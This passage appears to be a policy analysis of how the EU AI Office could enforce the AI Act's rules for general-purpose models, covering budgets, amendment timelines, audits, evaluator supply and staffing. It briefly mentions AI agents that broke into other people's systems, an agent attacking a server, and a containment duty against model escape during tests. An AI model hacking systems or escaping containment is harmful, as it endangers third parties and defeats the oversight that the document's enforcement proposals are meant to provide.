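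The €92 million a year that civil society groups want for AI enforcement would come to €644 million over seven years, or only 0.04% of the EU budget. But the news aggregator AiSeek, in *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026), put the latest budget proposal about 10% below the original plan. With a cut of that size, every department will be defending its own posts.

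The Omnibus slightly strengthens the Office's case for more staff. It added a rule to the Act that the Office must have "adequate resources", and its preamble says the Office should have "a sufficient number of permanent personnel". However, the posts the Commission advertised in 2026 are temporary contracts. The European Parliament and Council also set no staff number and made the rule subject to the normal budget procedure, so nobody could use it to demand 160 people.

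The Commission had also linked the budgetary impact of its original Omnibus proposal to the Office's new tasks. The proposal measures progress by the number of AI systems the Office supervises and of companies asking to join its regulatory sandbox. Neither figure would show whether the Office had enough staff to test a GPAI model.

### Amending the Act, and the 2028 evaluation

Only Parliament and the Council can create a supervisory fee, periodic penalty payments for model providers, a compulsory audit or a duty to contain models during tests. The Commission has to propose the change first. The Omnibus shows how quickly this can go:

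- the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025;
- the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's committees adopted their report five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026);
- the two sides reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert;
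- the Council gave its final approval in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026);
- the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

Lawmakers hurried because the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. A proposal on GPAI penalties would have no such deadline, and the original Act took more than three years, so one to two years is more realistic than eight months.

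An amendment could also leave the rules weaker. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, CCIA complained that the proposal did not raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk, as Kroet reported. The Commission can already raise the threshold by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months. But in a negotiation over the whole chapter, governments that wanted a higher threshold could demand one in exchange for accepting periodic penalty payments.

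One obvious occasion for changes is the evaluation of the AI Office that Article 112(5) of the Act requires from the Commission by 2 August 2028. The Commission must assess whether the Office works well, has enough powers, and needs an upgrade and more resources. The Omnibus did not move this date. Separate reviews of the Act's enforcement follow in 2029 and 2031, and both must consider whether the EU needs an agency.

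The evaluation of the Office's resources will arrive in August 2028, but the EU should have decided how much money is available by January 2028, when the new budget starts. If the Commission then proposed an amendment in September 2028 and it passed as quickly as the Omnibus, it would enter into force only in May 2029, a month before the European elections. A slower amendment would be left to the new Parliament.

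The Act sets 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the Commission's report, so the Commission could publish it earlier. It should publish at least the part on resources by June 2027, when governments may still be negotiating the budget. It would have less than a year of enforcement to judge, but that is long enough to see which posts are unfilled and which models nobody has tested.

### The reforms compared

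The dates below are the earliest plausible ones. They assume that the Commission starts in January 2027, by publishing a draft or proposal where one is needed, and matches the speeds above. The amendments will probably take longer.

| Reform | Route | Earliest date | Main cost | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request after each incident | AI Office decision | January 2027 | Staff time to read the answers | A report or credible tip |
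| Dated list of enforcement steps | AI Office decision | January 2027 | A few hours a month | Nothing |
| Standing list of outside experts | AI Office decision | Spring 2027 | Vetting and daily fees | Selection criteria |
| Independent safety unit | Commission decision | Mid-2027 | Less control for commissioners | Their agreement |
| Confidentiality for complainants, pay for panel alerts | Implementing regulation | June 2027 | About €150,000 a year for ten alerts | Support from national officials |
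| Yearly audit for signatories | Code of Practice | October 2027 | About 20 auditors, paid by companies | Companies willing to sign |
| Periodic penalty payments, interim measures, data retention orders | Amendment | September 2027 | Risk of weakening the Act | A Commission proposal |
| Containment duty during tests | Amendment | September 2027 | Secure test environments | A clear definition of an escape |
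| Supervisory fee | Amendment | September 2027 | Up to €92 million a year, paid by companies | A formula for dividing it |
| Compulsory audit for every provider of a model with systemic risk | Amendment | September 2027, then phased in | About 20 auditors, and delays if they are scarce | Accredited auditors |
| 160 people supervising models | EU budget | From January 2028 | Part of a €92 million yearly budget | A budget deal and enough candidates |
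| Independent agency | New law | Mid-2033 | Years of uncertainty for staff | More precise duties in Article 55 |

The reforms in the first three rows would make several of the others more useful. For example, an auditor can check a company's list of incidents much more easily if the Office has already demanded one.

### Audits and the supply of evaluators

A compulsory audit could leave the AI Office with fewer experts. Suppose 80 people are able and willing to test advanced models for either the companies or the Office. By the earlier estimates, outside evaluations of 30 models a year would take 55 of them, and yearly audits another 20. If the Office also wanted to hire 20, the total needed would be 95, 15 more than are available.

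The Office would probably lose that competition. At the assumed rate of €1,500 a day, an evaluator who worked 220 days a year would bring in €330,000 in fees, while the top salary in the Office's advertisements was about €100,000. Even after paying its overheads, an evaluation firm could easily offer more than the Office.

The rules on independence make the shortage of evaluators worse. The European Commission must consider an outside expert's recent contracts with AI companies. It can still appoint someone who recently audited Google, but the company under evaluation will object. If a law led nearly every good evaluator to work for the companies, the Commission could be left with hardly anyone whose independence was beyond dispute.

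The simplest solution is to have security auditors and accountants do the audits, since there are many more of them than specialist evaluators. They can do much of the work, because checking whether staff read the alarms or whether the company kept its logs does not require knowing how to make a model reveal a hidden ability. If they took over the audits, demand for specialist evaluators would fall from 95 to 75, just within the assumed supply.

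Paying evaluators through a common fund would also help, because their contracts would be with the fund rather than the companies. Phasing in the audits would help only if the Office used the extra time to recruit. Delaying the law by two years would achieve nothing if the Office's posts stayed empty.

### Early cases and voluntary cooperation

Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, so the Commission has some reason to fear that a harsh first case would drive them away. The Code includes promises that the Act does not, such as using independent external evaluators and not retaliating against them. If OpenAI left, its duties under Article 55 would remain, but those promises would lapse.

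OpenAI would not gain much by leaving the Code, however. It would face the closer questioning that non-signatories get, and might have to write what the European Commission calls a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with the Code's. Leaving also would not stop a case that the Commission had already opened.

A company can more credibly threaten not to sign a stricter Code, because refusing would not mean publicly breaking a promise. A hard-fought case in spring 2027 could therefore leave the AI Office with fewer signatures in October.

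The Office told companies in 2025 that it would not necessarily treat a signatory as breaking the Code for failing to carry out every commitment immediately after signing. That was reasonable when the rules were only weeks old, but signatories have now had more than a year to comply.

The choice of charge matters more than the date. If the Commission fined Anthropic for breaking a commitment in the Code of Practice, which Meta did not sign, other companies would conclude that signing was a mistake. A case about late incident reports, false answers to the Commission or poor cybersecurity would not have that effect, because the Act imposes the same duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk. Article 101 also gives the Commission room to reduce the fine for a company that reports its own failure within days.

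Waiting until companies have signed a new Code would be worse. By then the Commission would have had its powers for 14 months without opening a case, and the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems would have learned that signing the Code protects them.

### Stricter demands and delayed releases

Companies sometimes release AI products later in Europe or not at all. Four well-known cases from 2023 to 2025 show the reasons they give.

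| Product | What happened in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, 114 days after its US launch | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | Licence excluded EU-based developers from September 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rivals' products |
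| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, 81 days after its US launch | The need to comply with regulation, with no law named |

Two of the explanations cite particular laws other than the AI Act. Meta's complaint was mainly about whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. All four decisions also came before the Commission could enforce the GPAI rules, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do if the Commission demanded deeper access. They do show that a company will hold back a product when it is unsure what a regulator wants.

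Delaying a launch can benefit users. Google gave users more information and control over their data before it launched Bard in the EU. Europeans can also sometimes use a withheld model indirectly. Meta's licence let them use products that companies elsewhere had built on the Llama models.

The expense of testing is unlikely to keep a model out of Europe. The company in the earlier examples has a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. If a new model would raise its EU revenue by 20%, a 30-day delay would cost it about €33 million. An outside evaluation by five people over 20 days would cost €150,000 at the assumed rate. The company has a much stronger reason to keep the model out of Europe if it fears that a government will lose a copy of its weights, or if it cannot tell how long an inquiry will take.

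The Commission can reduce both fears without giving up much by testing models on the company's own machines in most cases and setting an end date for each evaluation. The Act does not require anyone's approval before a release, so an evaluation can take place while customers are already using the model. A company could not easily blame such an evaluation for a delayed launch.

If a developer withholds a model from Europe, it has no Chapter V duties for that model and the AI Office has no right to evaluate it, yet an agent running on the model in California can still attack a server in Graz. This is a reason to avoid demands that add little information but discourage developers from releasing models in Europe. It is not a good reason to abandon demands that would identify a dangerous model, since Europeans are hardly safer if the company sells it to them untested.

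### How to use 40 more posts

Even if companies cooperate, the Office has to choose between finding problems and pursuing them. The roughly 40 contract posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027 make a good example. At the top advertised salary they would cost about €4 million a year before pensions and offices. Suppose that all of them go to GPAI models, and that:

- each person spends 110 days a year on particular models or cases, half of their working time, as in the earlier calculation;
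- evaluating a model takes 100 days of technical work;
- a case lasts two years, about as long as the one against X, and each year takes 550 days of legal casework and 275 days of technical work.

The Office could give most of the posts to people who test models or to lawyers and investigators.

| | 30 testers, 10 caseworkers | 10 testers, 30 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical days a year | 3,300 | 1,100 |
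| Casework days a year | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| Cases at the same time | 2 | 4 |
| Technical days left over | 2,750 | 0 |
| Extra evaluations a year | 27 | 0 |
| Casework days left over | 0 | 1,100 |

With 30 testers, the Office could evaluate nearly every new model with systemic risk once. It could also run cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have no new caseworkers for a third company. If one evaluation in five revealed a serious problem, the Office would need to respond to about five companies a year, and it would have to settle for voluntary commitments from most of them. The companies would soon notice that the Office lacked the staff to pursue fines against them all.

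With 30 caseworkers, the Commission could pursue four companies at once and have enough legal staff for two more cases that needed no testing, such as one over a missing training summary. But the new staff could not evaluate models outside those cases, so the Commission would depend entirely on the safety unit's existing testers whenever it needed an evaluation before requesting better safeguards.

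Recruitment could change the result, because lawyers with EU passports are much easier to find than people who can test a model for biological risk. If the Office filled only half of the testing posts, each plan would support two cases. The plan with more testers would still allow 11 extra evaluations a year, while the other would leave 20 caseworkers without enough technical evidence to work on.

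If the Office could fill every post, 25 testers and 15 caseworkers would be enough for three cases and 19 evaluations. The third case would mean eight fewer evaluations a year than under the plan for 30 testers.
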